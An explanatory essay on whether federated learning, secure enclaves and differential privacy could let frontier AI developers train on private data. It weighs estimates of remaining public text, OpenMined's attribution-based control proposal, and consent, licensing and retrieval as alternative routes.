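# Will privacy technology unlock private data as the next driver of AI capability?

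## What frontier models are trained on and what the three privacy technologies do

Privacy technologies let people compute on data while limiting what others learn about it. Three matter most for artificial intelligence. Federated learning lets data holders train a model together without handing over their records. Enclaves are sealed areas of a processor designed to keep the machine's operator from reading their contents. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much a result can reveal about any one record.

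Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn mostly from public text on the web. Most private data, meaning data that the holder does not publish, has stayed out of their training. It includes hospital records, bank transactions, personal messages and internal company files. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them), may soon run short of public text. Some technologists expect privacy technology to give these companies access to private data and so drive the next stretch of progress. For that to happen, the technology would have to make the data available for training, and the data would have to improve the models.

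### Where data enters a model

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* divides model development into preparing data, pretraining, post-training, and improvement after release. Private data can enter at several of these stages and serves a different purpose at each.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer splits an enormous body of text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token slightly more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and much of its ability to write code. At this stage, a hospital's archive would be used as more text to predict.

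Post-training comes next. Some of it uses example answers written by people. A growing part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to favor what scored well. People supply the problems and a way to check the answers, and the model generates nearly all the text. According to *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report by the research group Epoch AI, the reasoning training of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 used an estimated tens of millions of tokens of checkable human-made data, and the model produced trillions of tokens while working on those problems. A fairly small private collection could therefore be valuable at this stage if it contains problems with known outcomes, such as scans that a later biopsy confirmed or insurance claims that turned out to be fraudulent.

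The last point of entry is run-time access, in which a trained model reads private documents during a task without changing its weights. For example, an employee can ask Gemini to summarize a contract in Google Workspace, and Google promises not to use that content to train generative models outside the customer's domain without permission. Run-time access can also lower the value of training data. Epoch AI points out that as models get better with search tools, developers have less reason to collect material that a search would find.

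Developers now publish an outline of their training data because the EU's AI Act requires it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists public datasets such as Common Crawl (a free archive of web pages), pages from the company's own crawler, material from partners, private datasets from third parties, and text generated by its earlier models. It also lists interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, unless users opt out, and work samples that the company commissioned from experienced professionals. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, has a similar list that also includes physical texts the company acquired and data from its employees' use of unreleased models. Developers therefore already train frontier models on some private data, which they buy or obtain by consent.

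### How much public text is left

The standard estimate of the effective stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It comes from Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). The paper forecasts with 80% confidence that developers will fully use this stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median year of 2028.

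Villalobos and colleagues first estimated the size of the web, using Google's index of roughly 250 billion pages as a proxy. They assumed 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens. After simulating the uncertainty in each input, they report 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of that text is junk, so they next discounted it for quality. Because there is no accepted measure of text quality, they counted one dataset as better than another if training on it gives a better model at a similar size. They relied on experiments such as one by Marion and colleagues, who got their best results after discarding half of a deduplicated web sample. From this evidence they judged that between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text is usable without much loss of performance.

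Then they scaled the remainder up again, because a developer can run the same text through a model more than once, though the gains shrink with each pass. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated that repetition can make a dataset worth 3 to 15 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues capped the factor at 5, since the top of that range would take far more than the one to four passes that developers usually make. As rough arithmetic, a fifth of 510 trillion is about 100 trillion distinct tokens of decent text, and tripling that for repetition gives the headline figure of 300 trillion.

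For the demand side they averaged two projections. One extends the historical trend, in which the largest datasets grew about 2.4-fold a year and had reached around 10 trillion tokens by 2024. At that pace a dataset passes 300 trillion in a little under four years. The other works backwards from computing power. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per weight per token, and a developer with a fixed budget gets the most capable model at about 20 tokens per weight. With $N$ weights and $D$ tokens, total computation is $C = 6ND$. Substituting $N = D/20$ gives

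$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac{20}{6}\,C}$$

A run of $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations, which Epoch AI expected in 2028, would call for about 400 trillion tokens.

Companies often "overtrain", deliberately using more text per weight than that optimum, because a smaller model trained on more text costs less to run for millions of users. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about ten times the optimal number of tokens per weight. If the industry overtrains by a factor of five, the date of full use moves up to 2027, and at a factor of 100 it moves up to 2025.

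Using all the available text would not by itself halt progress. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers could keep enlarging models on a fixed dataset and get the equivalent of up to a hundredfold increase in computing before the gains flatten out. They also expected developers to get around the data limit with synthetic data (text that models generate), other kinds of data such as images, and more efficient learning.

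The estimate has changed a great deal before. In 2022, Epoch AI put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would exhaust it by 2024. Two findings then overturned that. Carefully filtered web pages can be better training text than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. Models can also benefit from training on the same text more than once, which raised it another two- to fivefold. Neither finding added text to the web, but the usable stock depends heavily on training methods, which keep changing.

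Epoch AI does not appear to have revised the figure since 2024. In a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, it repeats the range of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens and says that on current trends frontier training runs could use the whole stock before 2030. It puts recent dataset growth slightly higher, at 2.7-fold a year, and stresses that data in general will not run out by then, because images, video and synthetic text can fill the gap. The ten latest entries in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which run to December 3, 2026, and the ten latest issues of its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, do not re-estimate the stock.

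The forecast window opened this year, but the developers' disclosures are too coarse to show how close they are to the limit. OpenAI and Anthropic both tick the EU form's top bracket for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens", which would cover a run on 15 trillion tokens as well as one on 300 trillion. There is some indirect evidence of scarcity. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, says that a shortage of high-quality web text held back progress in 2025, while reinforcement learning kept the overall pace up. The paper makes this judgment in passing and does not measure the effect.

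Villalobos and colleagues deliberately left private data out of their count. They estimated that social platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens, and that adding both would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, since datasets more than double every year. They doubted that developers would get even that much, for three reasons. Training on messages would gravely violate the writers' privacy and probably bring legal challenges, social media text is probably worse than web text, and the data is split among competing companies, so no single training run is likely to get all of it. Privacy technology could help with the first and third problems, but it cannot improve the text. *No, AI hasn't run out of data*, from OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, rejects the idea of a shortage altogether, and its argument is part of the wider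 case for opening private data.

### What each technology hides

The older way to protect people in a dataset is de-identification, removing or altering names, addresses and other details that point to a person. It often fails because an attacker can identify people by linking the stripped records to another dataset (Oualha, *SoK*, 2025). Trained models can also leak their training data. Language models memorize some passages and can repeat them word for word, and an outsider can sometimes infer whether a particular record was in the training data just by querying the model.

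Some newer methods, such as homomorphic encryption, are too slow for training at this scale. Homomorphic encryption lets a program compute on data without decrypting it, but this can take up to a million times as long as computing on unencrypted data, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the US Congress's audit agency. That leaves federated learning, enclaves and differential privacy as the realistic candidates for large models.

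In federated learning, each data holder trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends only the resulting weight changes to a coordinator. The coordinator averages these changes and sends out the updated model for another round. This hides the raw records from the coordinator and the other holders, but an attacker who sees a holder's weight changes can use them to approximate the original records. The attacker invents a dummy record, computes the weight change it would cause, and keeps altering the record until that change matches the real one, at which point the dummy resembles the original. The developer also has to give each participant a copy of the model, which a company guarding valuable weights may not want to do.

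An enclave hides data from whoever runs the computer, including a cloud company's administrators and the developer's own engineers. The data arrives encrypted, and the processor decrypts it only inside the isolated area. Before sending anything, the data holder can ask for an attestation, a hardware-signed report of which code the enclave is running. The enclave does not protect the output. If the approved code trains a model and releases it, everything the model has memorized is released too. The data holder also has to trust the chip maker.

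Differential privacy hides each individual record's influence from anyone who sees the result. In training, the developer usually achieves this by capping how far any one example can move the weights and then adding random noise. Formally, a procedure $M$ satisfies the definition if, for any two datasets $A$ and $B$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(A) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(B) \in S] + \delta$$

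Epsilon ($\varepsilon$) sets the strength of the guarantee, and delta ($\delta$) is a small allowance for failure. At an epsilon of 0.1, one record can change the probability of any result by up to about 10%. At 8, the bound allows a factor of nearly 3,000, which is a very weak formal guarantee. Whoever runs the training still sees the raw data, and the model can still reveal a fact that appears in many records.

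Suppose a frontier developer wants to train on ten hospitals' notes on patients with a rare metabolic disease. Federated learning would keep the notes inside each hospital, which addresses the fear of a breach at the developer. But the developer would still receive each hospital's changes to the weights, and a dishonest engineer could try to reconstruct notes from them. The hospitals might therefore insist that the changes be averaged inside an enclave that releases only the combined result, so that nobody at the developer could see one hospital's contribution. The finished model might still reveal a patient's history to a user, and these patients are at particular risk because models tend to memorize rare cases, as Oualha notes. Differential privacy is meant to reduce the risk of that leak, but the noise that masks one patient among a few dozen also obscures most of what the notes could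 teach the model about the disease.

Engineers often combine the methods for this reason, and they can also swap one for another. The hospitals could send encrypted notes straight into an enclave instead of using federated learning. This is simpler to run, but copies of the notes leave the hospitals. No combination settles whether the law or the patients allow the data to be used.

### What would count as a yes

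Privacy technology will have made private data a driver of frontier AI when a leading general model improves measurably because of private data that its developer could access only through that technology.

The word "general" excludes specialist models. Hospitals can jointly train a useful tumor detector, and phone makers can improve predictive text without collecting what people type, but neither is much evidence about the next Claude or Gemini. The gain also has to be in the model itself. An enclave that lets a finished model read a bank's files may be very valuable to the bank, but it doesn't make the model more capable for anyone else, so run-time access does not count. Reinforcement learning on tasks drawn from private records would count, because it changes the weights.

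"Only" is the hardest condition to check. Data that a developer licenses, or that users agree to share, fails it. So do chat logs that a developer already holds, even if it applies differential privacy to them. A contract would pass if the data holder would have refused to sign it without the enclave. Showing a measurable gain would require comparing models trained with and without the data, and developers seldom publish such comparisons.

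Neither OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra nor Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5 mentions federated learning, enclaves or differential privacy. This is weak evidence that they weren't used, because the EU form has no question about them. But the form does have an optional box for other information about data processing, which both companies marked as not applicable. Google's *Generative AI and Privacy policy recommendations* credits differential privacy and federated learning with "helping us to train AI models", a phrase that could cover phone keyboard models as well as Gemini.

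## The case that privacy technology will open private data to AI developers

The fullest argument that privacy technology will give developers access to private data is *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, a 2025 essay by Andrew Trask and Lacey Strahm published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Trask is the executive director of OpenMined and a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Strahm is OpenMined's head of policy. They think that the data exists but developers lack access to it, and that owners would open their archives if they could control each use and earn money from it.

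### The figures

Trask and Strahm start from the history of AI. Image recognition took off after the release of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, simplified an earlier design so that it could process more data. OpenAI then built GPT-1 and GPT-2 mainly by assembling larger datasets, with little change to the transformer. Trask and Strahm compare adding chips without adding data to giving a truck a sedan's fuel, which lets it move but not go far. One of their examples weakens this argument, though. DeepMind's Atari and Go programs learned largely from games they played themselves, so that advance needed no data owner's permission.

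The largest training set in Trask and Strahm's table, for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, has 30 trillion tokens, or about 180 terabytes, which would fit on a few dozen hard drives. They put GPT-4 at 78 terabytes and DeepSeek's model at 89, and they found nothing above 180 among the 952 models for which Epoch AI has a figure. Some developers keep their dataset sizes secret, but training on a set 10 or 100 times larger would take 10 or 100 times as much computation, and Trask and Strahm think the leading companies don't use enough chips for that.

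They compare this with the 180 zettabytes that people, companies and governments have digitized, a total that doubles every two years. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, so the ratio is a billion to one. The "million" in the title matches their comparison with the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, and understates the gap with training sets.

Neither ratio is for text alone. The zettabytes include sensor readings, video and duplicates, and it's unclear how much of that could teach a language model anything. The ratio for text is far smaller. OpenMined's *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* estimates that people write about 150 trillion tokens a day, or 55,000 trillion a year. The yearly total is roughly 3,500 times the largest training sets. If developers could get all of it, one year's writing would let datasets keep growing at their historical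 rate of 2.4-fold a year for about nine years. But that total is more than 25 times what Villalobos and colleagues estimated for the entire stock of text on social platforms and messaging apps combined, and the two estimates are hard to reconcile.

### Why owners keep their data

Trask and Strahm blame a failed market. A buyer of data receives a copy, and the seller loses control of it. Each sale adds to the supply, pushes the price down and creates a new competitor, because the buyer can use the copy or resell it. The same data can also serve thousands of purposes, but the seller can't charge for each one. A company that buys a supermarket chain's purchase records to forecast demand, for example, could also use them to score borrowers, target advertising or advise a rival chain on prices. The safest response is not to sell, and Trask and Strahm point out that Meta, Apple and Google mostly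 keep their data for their own use.

AI makes this worse through what OpenMined calls use bundling. An owner who lets a developer train on its data supports every prediction the model makes. A hospital might want to help doctors diagnose cancer but not help an insurer set premiums, and it can't agree to one without the other. OpenMined argues that most owners would support at least some predictions if they could choose, but it offers no survey or trial as evidence.

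Some owners do sell access to their data. OpenMined's *Why Blocking, Licensing & Pay-to-Access Are Insufficient* (2026) puts the value of News Corp's five-year deal with OpenAI at $250 million. OpenMined objects that the publisher sets a price once, can't see how the developer uses the text, and can't charge more if it turns out to be valuable. Each license also improves the developer's model, which strengthens the developer's bargaining position with the next publisher.

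### Structured transparency

The proposed remedy grew out of a theory about how to use information without handing it over, which Trask, Bluemke and colleagues set out in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules on who can learn what, when they can learn it, and what they can do with it. The researcher Eric Drexler suggested the name. A secret ballot is an old example, because the public learns the total without learning how anyone voted. Similarly, a bomb-sniffing dog can show that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

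Trask and colleagues saw three obstacles. The copy problem is that whoever receives information can pass it on. The bundling problem is that one fact often comes attached to others. For example, a driver's license that proves someone's age also shows their height and eye color. The recursive oversight problem is that an inspector who checks for misuse must see the data, so someone else has to watch the inspector. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) added the edit problem, which is that the recipient can't tell whether the sender altered the information first.

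A complete system would have to provide five things:

- input privacy, so that whoever runs the computation can't see the data
- output privacy, so that the recipient can't work back from the result to the data
- input verification, so that the recipient can check where the data came from
- output verification, so that an outsider can check that the computation ran correctly
- flow governance, so that the agreed parties decide who may change the rules

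Enclaves and federated learning provide input privacy, while differential privacy provides output privacy. Trask and colleagues were optimistic about the bundling and oversight problems but conceded that the copy problem "can never truly be solved", only reduced with the help of law and social pressure.

### How attribution-based control would work

Attribution-based control applies this thinking to AI models. It is a standard, not a particular technology, and it requires that data owners can control which predictions their data supports and that users can control which sources contribute to the predictions they receive. Federated learning alone does not meet the standard. OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* explains that federated learning can keep a hospital's records private, but the hospital still cannot control how the finished model uses them.

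Ordinary training adds every example's adjustments to the same weights, so you can't tell afterward what each source contributed, just as a total of 7 could come from 1 + 6 or 2 + 5. OpenMined would replace some of the addition with concatenation, which keeps the 1 and the 6 side by side. A model could learn things nobody owns, such as grammar and arithmetic, in a common section where all sources mix. Knowledge that belongs to someone, such as a company's manufacturing process, would go into a separate section for each source. OpenMined suggests using differential privacy to control what enters the common section, since tightly limiting each source's influence lets through only the patterns that many sources share.

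In the full design, a hospital trains its own section of the model inside an enclave on graphics chips. That section could be one "expert" in a mixture of experts (a model whose sub-networks handle different queries) or a database that the model consults. The owners encrypt their sections, and a coordinator combines them using homomorphic encryption.

A doctor asking a question picks the sources, perhaps university hospitals and peer-reviewed journals. The system encrypts the question and sends it to the enclaves of the sources' owners. Each enclave computes its part of the answer without exposing the question to the owner. The parties then merge the parts using secure multi-party computation, which lets them calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Each owner also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its calculation was correct without revealing the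 data behind it. Differential privacy limits how much of the data a user could reconstruct by asking repeatedly. Each owner is paid for that use of its data.

Trask and Strahm describe the technology as mature and compare its overhead to that of HTTPS, the encryption that websites use, but they give no measurements. In a Hacker News discussion of the essay, one commenter called the homomorphic step a hand wave because such encryption is so slow. Trask replied that combining the pieces takes only addition, as in the averaging step of federated learning, and that homomorphic encryption does addition quickly. That is a good answer on speed, but OpenMined also blames addition for erasing sources. Averaging can therefore build only the common section, and the design needs some other way to combine the owners' sections.

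The two criteria can also conflict with the encryption. An owner who wants to approve some predictions and refuse others has to know something about each question, but the design hides the questions. Software inside the enclave could apply the owner's rules, but it would have to determine the purpose of each question, and the owner couldn't check its individual decisions.

### The public program and what followed

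Trask and Strahm don't expect the leading companies to build this, because each profits from data that its rivals lack. They want the US government to repeat what it did with ARPANET, the military research network that grew into the internet. The defense research agency DARPA would set up a small team to assemble and test the parts. The National Science Foundation would subsidize early adopters, possibly through the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers shared computing and data, and would require each institution to use the system throughout. The standards agency NIST would write the technical standards and promote them abroad.

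None of the three agencies appears to have started such a program. In September 2025 the NSF offered $35 million for a permanent NAIRR operations center, according to OpenMined's *Two Years In*, but that money is for running the resource as a whole. NAIRR has also approved a project between OpenMined and Indiana University that will use a small language model in an enclave to strip identifying details from medical notes, but the project doesn't involve attribution. In June 2026 the NSF and DARPA announced AI Forge, a joint program with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It includes all three agencies that Trask and Strahm named, but its research is on national security.

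OpenMined has built part of the design. Its Syft protocol, which it describes in *Federating AI with Attribution-Based Control*, lets each owner turn documents into a searchable database on the owner's own machines. A user chooses which owners to query. Each owner's software then applies rules on access, price and what it may release, and can hold a request for a person to review. Syft combines the results in sequence with their sources attached, and can do so in an enclave if the results are confidential.

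News publishers, book publishers and academic institutions are piloting Syft. In principle it meets both criteria, though through retrieval, a form of run-time access, rather than training. FlexOlmo, a language model that combines separately trained modules, comes closer to meeting them by training on the owners' data.

### Who else makes the case

The World Economic Forum's *The data AI needs most is the data we protect most closely* (2026) argues that synthetic data inherits the gaps in the real data behind it, so lenders, hospitals and fraud teams need real data, and that privacy technology would let them learn from it without exchanging it. The main evidence is a trial in South Africa, where a grocery chain and several banks matched coded customer records in a protected environment and trained models on the matched records. The models scored eight million people with no credit history,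 and 3.2 million of them qualified for affordable credit that lenders would otherwise have refused them. Adding the grocery data raised accuracy by 41%.

Those two counts of people also appear in a case study by Omnisient, a company that sells this kind of data matching. According to Omnisient, the grocer now earns money from banks that subscribe to its data. The Forum's writer doesn't mention the company. ITWeb's *Africa's largest retailer among investors in data collaboration start-up* (2022) reported that Shoprite had helped lead an investment round in Omnisient, and that the banks Investec and Nedbank already held shares. The success story therefore comes from parties with money in the product. *Using Grocery Data for Credit Decisions*, an academic study, gives the basic finding some outside support. It found that grocery data improves lending decisions, especially for people without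 credit scores, and that the data's value fades as a borrower builds a credit history. Both results concern credit scoring, which is much narrower than what a frontier model does.

OpenMined has a different interest. It gives Syft away and says publishers keep all the revenue, but a federal program of the kind Trask and Strahm propose would fund its field and could make its protocol a standard. Some of the apparent spread of the idea also comes from OpenMined's staff. For example, it was OpenMined's Ronnie Falcon who compared the 180 zettabytes with today's training sets in the AI Alliance's *the week ai sovereignty became an engineering discipline* (2026).

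### Whether owners would take the money

A grocer gives up little by selling data to banks, because they don't compete with it. Selling is a harder choice for an owner whose data gives it an edge over rivals. Suppose a bank's fraud records save it $50 million a year that its competitors lose. If a shared model learned the patterns in those records, the competitors would catch up, and the bank would want royalties to cover the lost advantage. Trask and Strahm do not estimate what an owner would earn.

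The largest technology companies have still more reason to withhold their data. *Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) attributes the advantage of firms such as Google, Microsoft and Meta to their ability to combine user data, operational data, licensed collections and scraped text. Keeping this data together is likely to earn them more than a royalty on any one part of it would. These firms also hold a large share of the world's private messages and posts.

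OpenMined answers that under attribution-based control the bank could refuse to serve its rivals. Syft already lets an owner see who is asking and check their identity. OpenMined's *What Is "Network Sourced" AI?* (2026) adds that information is valuable because some people have it and others don't, so owners should release insights in small, measured doses and keep the rest scarce. When a Hacker News commenter doubted that companies accused of taking text without paying would ever pay honestly, Trask replied that the proposal relies on enforcement, not trust.

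But whoever receives an answer can copy it. A developer could buy thousands of answers, train its next model on them and never pay again. Owners could slow this down by raising prices or limiting queries, but they could not prevent it. Payment per use should therefore appeal most to owners who already want to sell but distrust the buyer, as many publishers do. It is much less attractive to a company that profits from being the only one with the data.

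### Whether a model can keep its sources apart

Payment per use also depends on knowing which source an answer came from. In an ordinary model, researchers try to work this out after training by estimating how much each training example changed a given prediction. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* reports that its method was the best at identifying the examples that influenced a prediction, but that BM25, a much simpler keyword-search formula, was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Some influential examples contained nothing about the fact and only strengthened the model's general expectations, for instance about common names. A royalty based on influence could therefore pay someone whose text never stated the fact. The mismatch shrank as models grew, which may make this approach more workable at frontier scale.

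OpenMined agrees that tracing after training is unreliable, so it wants to separate the sources from the start. It acknowledges that this rests on three untested assumptions: that a network can separate common knowledge from source-specific knowledge, divide the source-specific part by owner, and combine the owners' sections efficiently when it answers.

The evidence is thin for a claim about frontier models. Several of OpenMined's figures come from MNIST, a small set of handwritten digits that even simple programs read well. Differential privacy cut accuracy there from 98.3% to 90%, and federated learning across dissimilar datasets cut it from 98.69% to 96.29%. A method called PATE, in which separately trained "teacher" models vote on each answer, did better, reaching 98.5% compared with 99.2% for a model without privacy protection. The most impressive result is RETRO, a language model of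 7.5 billion weights that matched the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 by looking things up in a database. It shows that a model can keep much of its knowledge outside its weights, but not that thousands of owners could each control a share of that knowledge.

Even if all three assumptions hold, the design forces a trade-off between improving the model for everyone and keeping owners in control of their data. Whatever a model learns in the common section improves it for everyone, but the owner can no longer control it. An owner does keep control of what is in their own section, which helps only when they agree to a query. Developers want the first kind of learning, while attribution-based control promises owners the second. Trask seems to accept that this leads away from conventional pretraining, and in the Hacker News discussion expected new data to enter AI in "more inference-like ways", somewhere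 between pretraining and retrieval.

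## The case that private data will reach AI by contract, consent and run-time access

Companies already use frontier models on private data without attribution-based control, federated learning or differential privacy. They connect a trained model to their files and let it read whatever a task requires. To get training data, developers license archives, pay experts to write down what they know, and ask users to share their chats. If these routes supply enough data, privacy technology would solve a problem that developers have mostly worked around.

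### Ellison's claim and Oracle's product

Larry Ellison, co-founder of the database company Oracle, thinks the next stage of AI depends on private data. On an earnings call in December 2025, he said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and xAI all train on the same public internet data, which makes their models "basically the same" and quickly turns them into commodities. He suggested that private enterprise data could be worth more than the current boom in chips and data centers, according to MITSMR Middle East's *All LLMs Are Trained on the Same Data*. Oracle (2025), the slides for Ellison's October 2025 presentation, promised customers that reasoning over public and private data together would give the most valuable results.

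Oracle's AI Data Platform doesn't train a model on anyone's records, although Ellison's claim sounds like a forecast about training. The platform connects existing models (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 were among those on the slides) to a customer's data through retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. Ellison could be entirely right about the value of this without it making the next general model any more capable.

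Oracle also has a large financial stake in the claim. Many companies keep their most valuable data in its databases, and by the time of the call it expected capital spending of about $50 billion for the fiscal year, up from the $35 billion it expected three months earlier. Ellison's premise that the leading models all learn from the same material is also too strong, because OpenAI and Anthropic list private datasets and users' chats alongside web pages in their EU training summaries.

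### What a model gains from data it only reads

Retrieval starts before anyone asks a question. Software splits the documents into passages and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Oracle's database does this automatically, even for files that the customer stores with another company such as Amazon. When an employee asks something, the software converts the question into a vector too and looks for the closest passages. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector $q$ and a passage's vector $d$:

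$$\text{similarity}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

A score near 1 usually means the question and the passage are about the same thing. The software copies the few highest-scoring passages into the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them.

An agent, a model that works through a task in steps, can take actions as well as look things up. It starts with a list of tools, such as a customer database and an email account. The model writes a request to one of them, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back into the prompt as text for the model to use in deciding on its next request. In Oracle's example, a user asks which customers are likely to buy another product in the next six months and which one, then has the system email a prospect the three best customer references.

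These connections can spread the data further than the owner expects. Many of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for linking models to outside services. OpenAI warns developers that anything a model sends to an MCP server outside OpenAI falls under that service's retention policy. Anthropic revised its consumer privacy policy in July 2026 partly for this reason. According to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the policy now covers what the company shares when a user connects an app and what it receives in return.

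A model can do a lot with data it reads but isn't trained on, such as checking a clause in a contract signed yesterday or copying the style of a few good reports. But it can use only what fits in the prompt. Suppose a hospital has a million patient notes of 500 tokens each, and the model can take in a million tokens at once. It can then read 2,000 notes, or 0.2% of the archive. That is enough to answer a question about one patient, but not to discover which subtle combination of symptoms tends to precede a rare disease, because most of the evidence is in notes the model hasn't read.

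An agent can partly get around this by writing a program that counts symptoms across the whole archive, but the agent has to specify what to count. Training can pick up patterns that nobody thought to look for, and it makes them available to every later user of the model.

### How developers get private data for training

Developers get permission to train on consumers' chats mostly through an account setting. Anthropic changed its setting in August 2025. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (Anthropic, 2025) required existing users to accept the new terms and choose a setting by October 8 to keep using Claude. The change applied to new and resumed chats and to sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on consumer plans. Anthropic expected the data to improve Claude's coding, analysis and reasoning.

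Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice, which it did, but Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, called it a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic had previously trained on chats only if a user turned the setting on, and under the new policy it could do so unless the user turned it off. Whatever the setting, Anthropic reserves the right in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* to use feedback that people send through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and to train misuse detectors on chats flagged for safety review. It de-identifies chats by removing the user's ID before using them and filtering sensitive details, but de-identification often fails.

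OpenAI moved the other way with business customers. It trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on text that customers had sent through its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. Since March 1, 2023, it has not trained on API data unless the customer opts in. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* extends the same promise to its products for companies, schools and hospitals. The two changes show that a developer can change its defaults in either direction, so a data owner who relies on the current terms is also relying on the developer not to change them unfavorably.

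Business customers can still volunteer their data, and OpenAI invites them to share API traffic, evaluations and fine-tuning data. It has given free usage in return for some of this data, under the terms of its 2025 notice to developers, *Good News! Extended*. Companies that build on the models have their own terms. The September 2026 policy of Cursor, an AI code editor, allows training on customers' code and prompts only when they have switched off Privacy Mode, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Cursor data use privacy overview*.

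| Route | Current terms | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats and coding sessions | Anthropic trains on them if the user allows it and then keeps them for five years; otherwise it keeps them for 30 days. OpenAI may train on personal ChatGPT and Codex use unless the user opts out. | Nothing |
| Code written in third-party tools | Cursor may train on code and prompts when Privacy Mode is off (ConductAtlas) | Nothing reported |
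| Business data | OpenAI excludes it by default and accepts it by explicit opt-in. Anthropic left its commercial plans out of the 2025 change. | In 2025, up to 1 million free tokens a day on larger OpenAI models and 10 million on smaller ones |
| Licensed archives | OpenAI trains on data from third-party partnerships | $250 million over five years for News Corp's text |
| Datasets bought from companies | Anthropic gets them under commercial agreements | Not disclosed |
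| Experts' work | OpenAI commissions work samples from professionals; Anthropic uses material from crowd workers | Not disclosed |

Consumer chats could supply more text in a year than the largest training set that Trask and Strahm list, which has 30 trillion tokens. If 500 million people each typed 150 words a day, or about 200 tokens, they would produce 100 billion tokens a day and about 36 trillion a year. Much of this would be short, repetitive requests, and some users would opt out. The chats' more distinctive value is that they record how people respond to answers. When a programmer rejects a fix and explains why, the AI developer gets a real problem, a failed attempt and a correction, which are useful for post-training.

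The business opt-in is much smaller. An organization that hit both of OpenAI's 2025 limits every day would share about 4 billion tokens a year, so matching that 30-trillion-token dataset would take roughly 7,500 of them. Some of those tokens would be the models' own output.

Buying company archives is harder to assess. Anthropic discloses that it buys datasets from businesses, but not whether those datasets include internal email, project files or customer records. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes what it pays. A company that has closed down has less to lose by selling its archive than a working company does, because it has no competitive edge to protect and may have few other assets left to sell.

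Experts can write training material so that developers don't need private archives. A retired fraud investigator, for example, can write 200 realistic cases, each with the correct answer, without sharing any bank records. This suits reinforcement learning, which needs relatively little human-made material. Developers also learn from working inside customer companies. Engineers at OpenAI's subsidiary, the Deployment Company, build AI systems around a customer's work. In the process they produce test cases and grading standards, and each contract determines who owns them.

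But experts can't write down everything they know. The hedge fund Bridgewater tested leading models on six document-analysis tasks, and they scored below 80% even with prompts from its own specialists. Bridgewater then trained an open-weight Chinese model on examples its experts had labeled, and that model scored 84.7%. This is one firm's result on its own tasks, but it suggests that records of real decisions contain some judgment that experts' written instructions miss.

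### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, publicly asked whether this kind of data collection had helped OpenAI solve a famous problem. He asked this while announcing several results about the equations of fluid motion with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI had told him privately about its own proof, which it published 12 hours after his announcement. The proof shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time even when the motion starts smoothly. This settled one of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Buckmaster and Alpöge's results were closely related, and one showed a similar breakdown in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.

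Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked with several AI models, and Buckmaster says they put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a direction it had learned about from their work, and whether their private Codex material had played a role. He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data. The two sides also disagree about authorship and credit.

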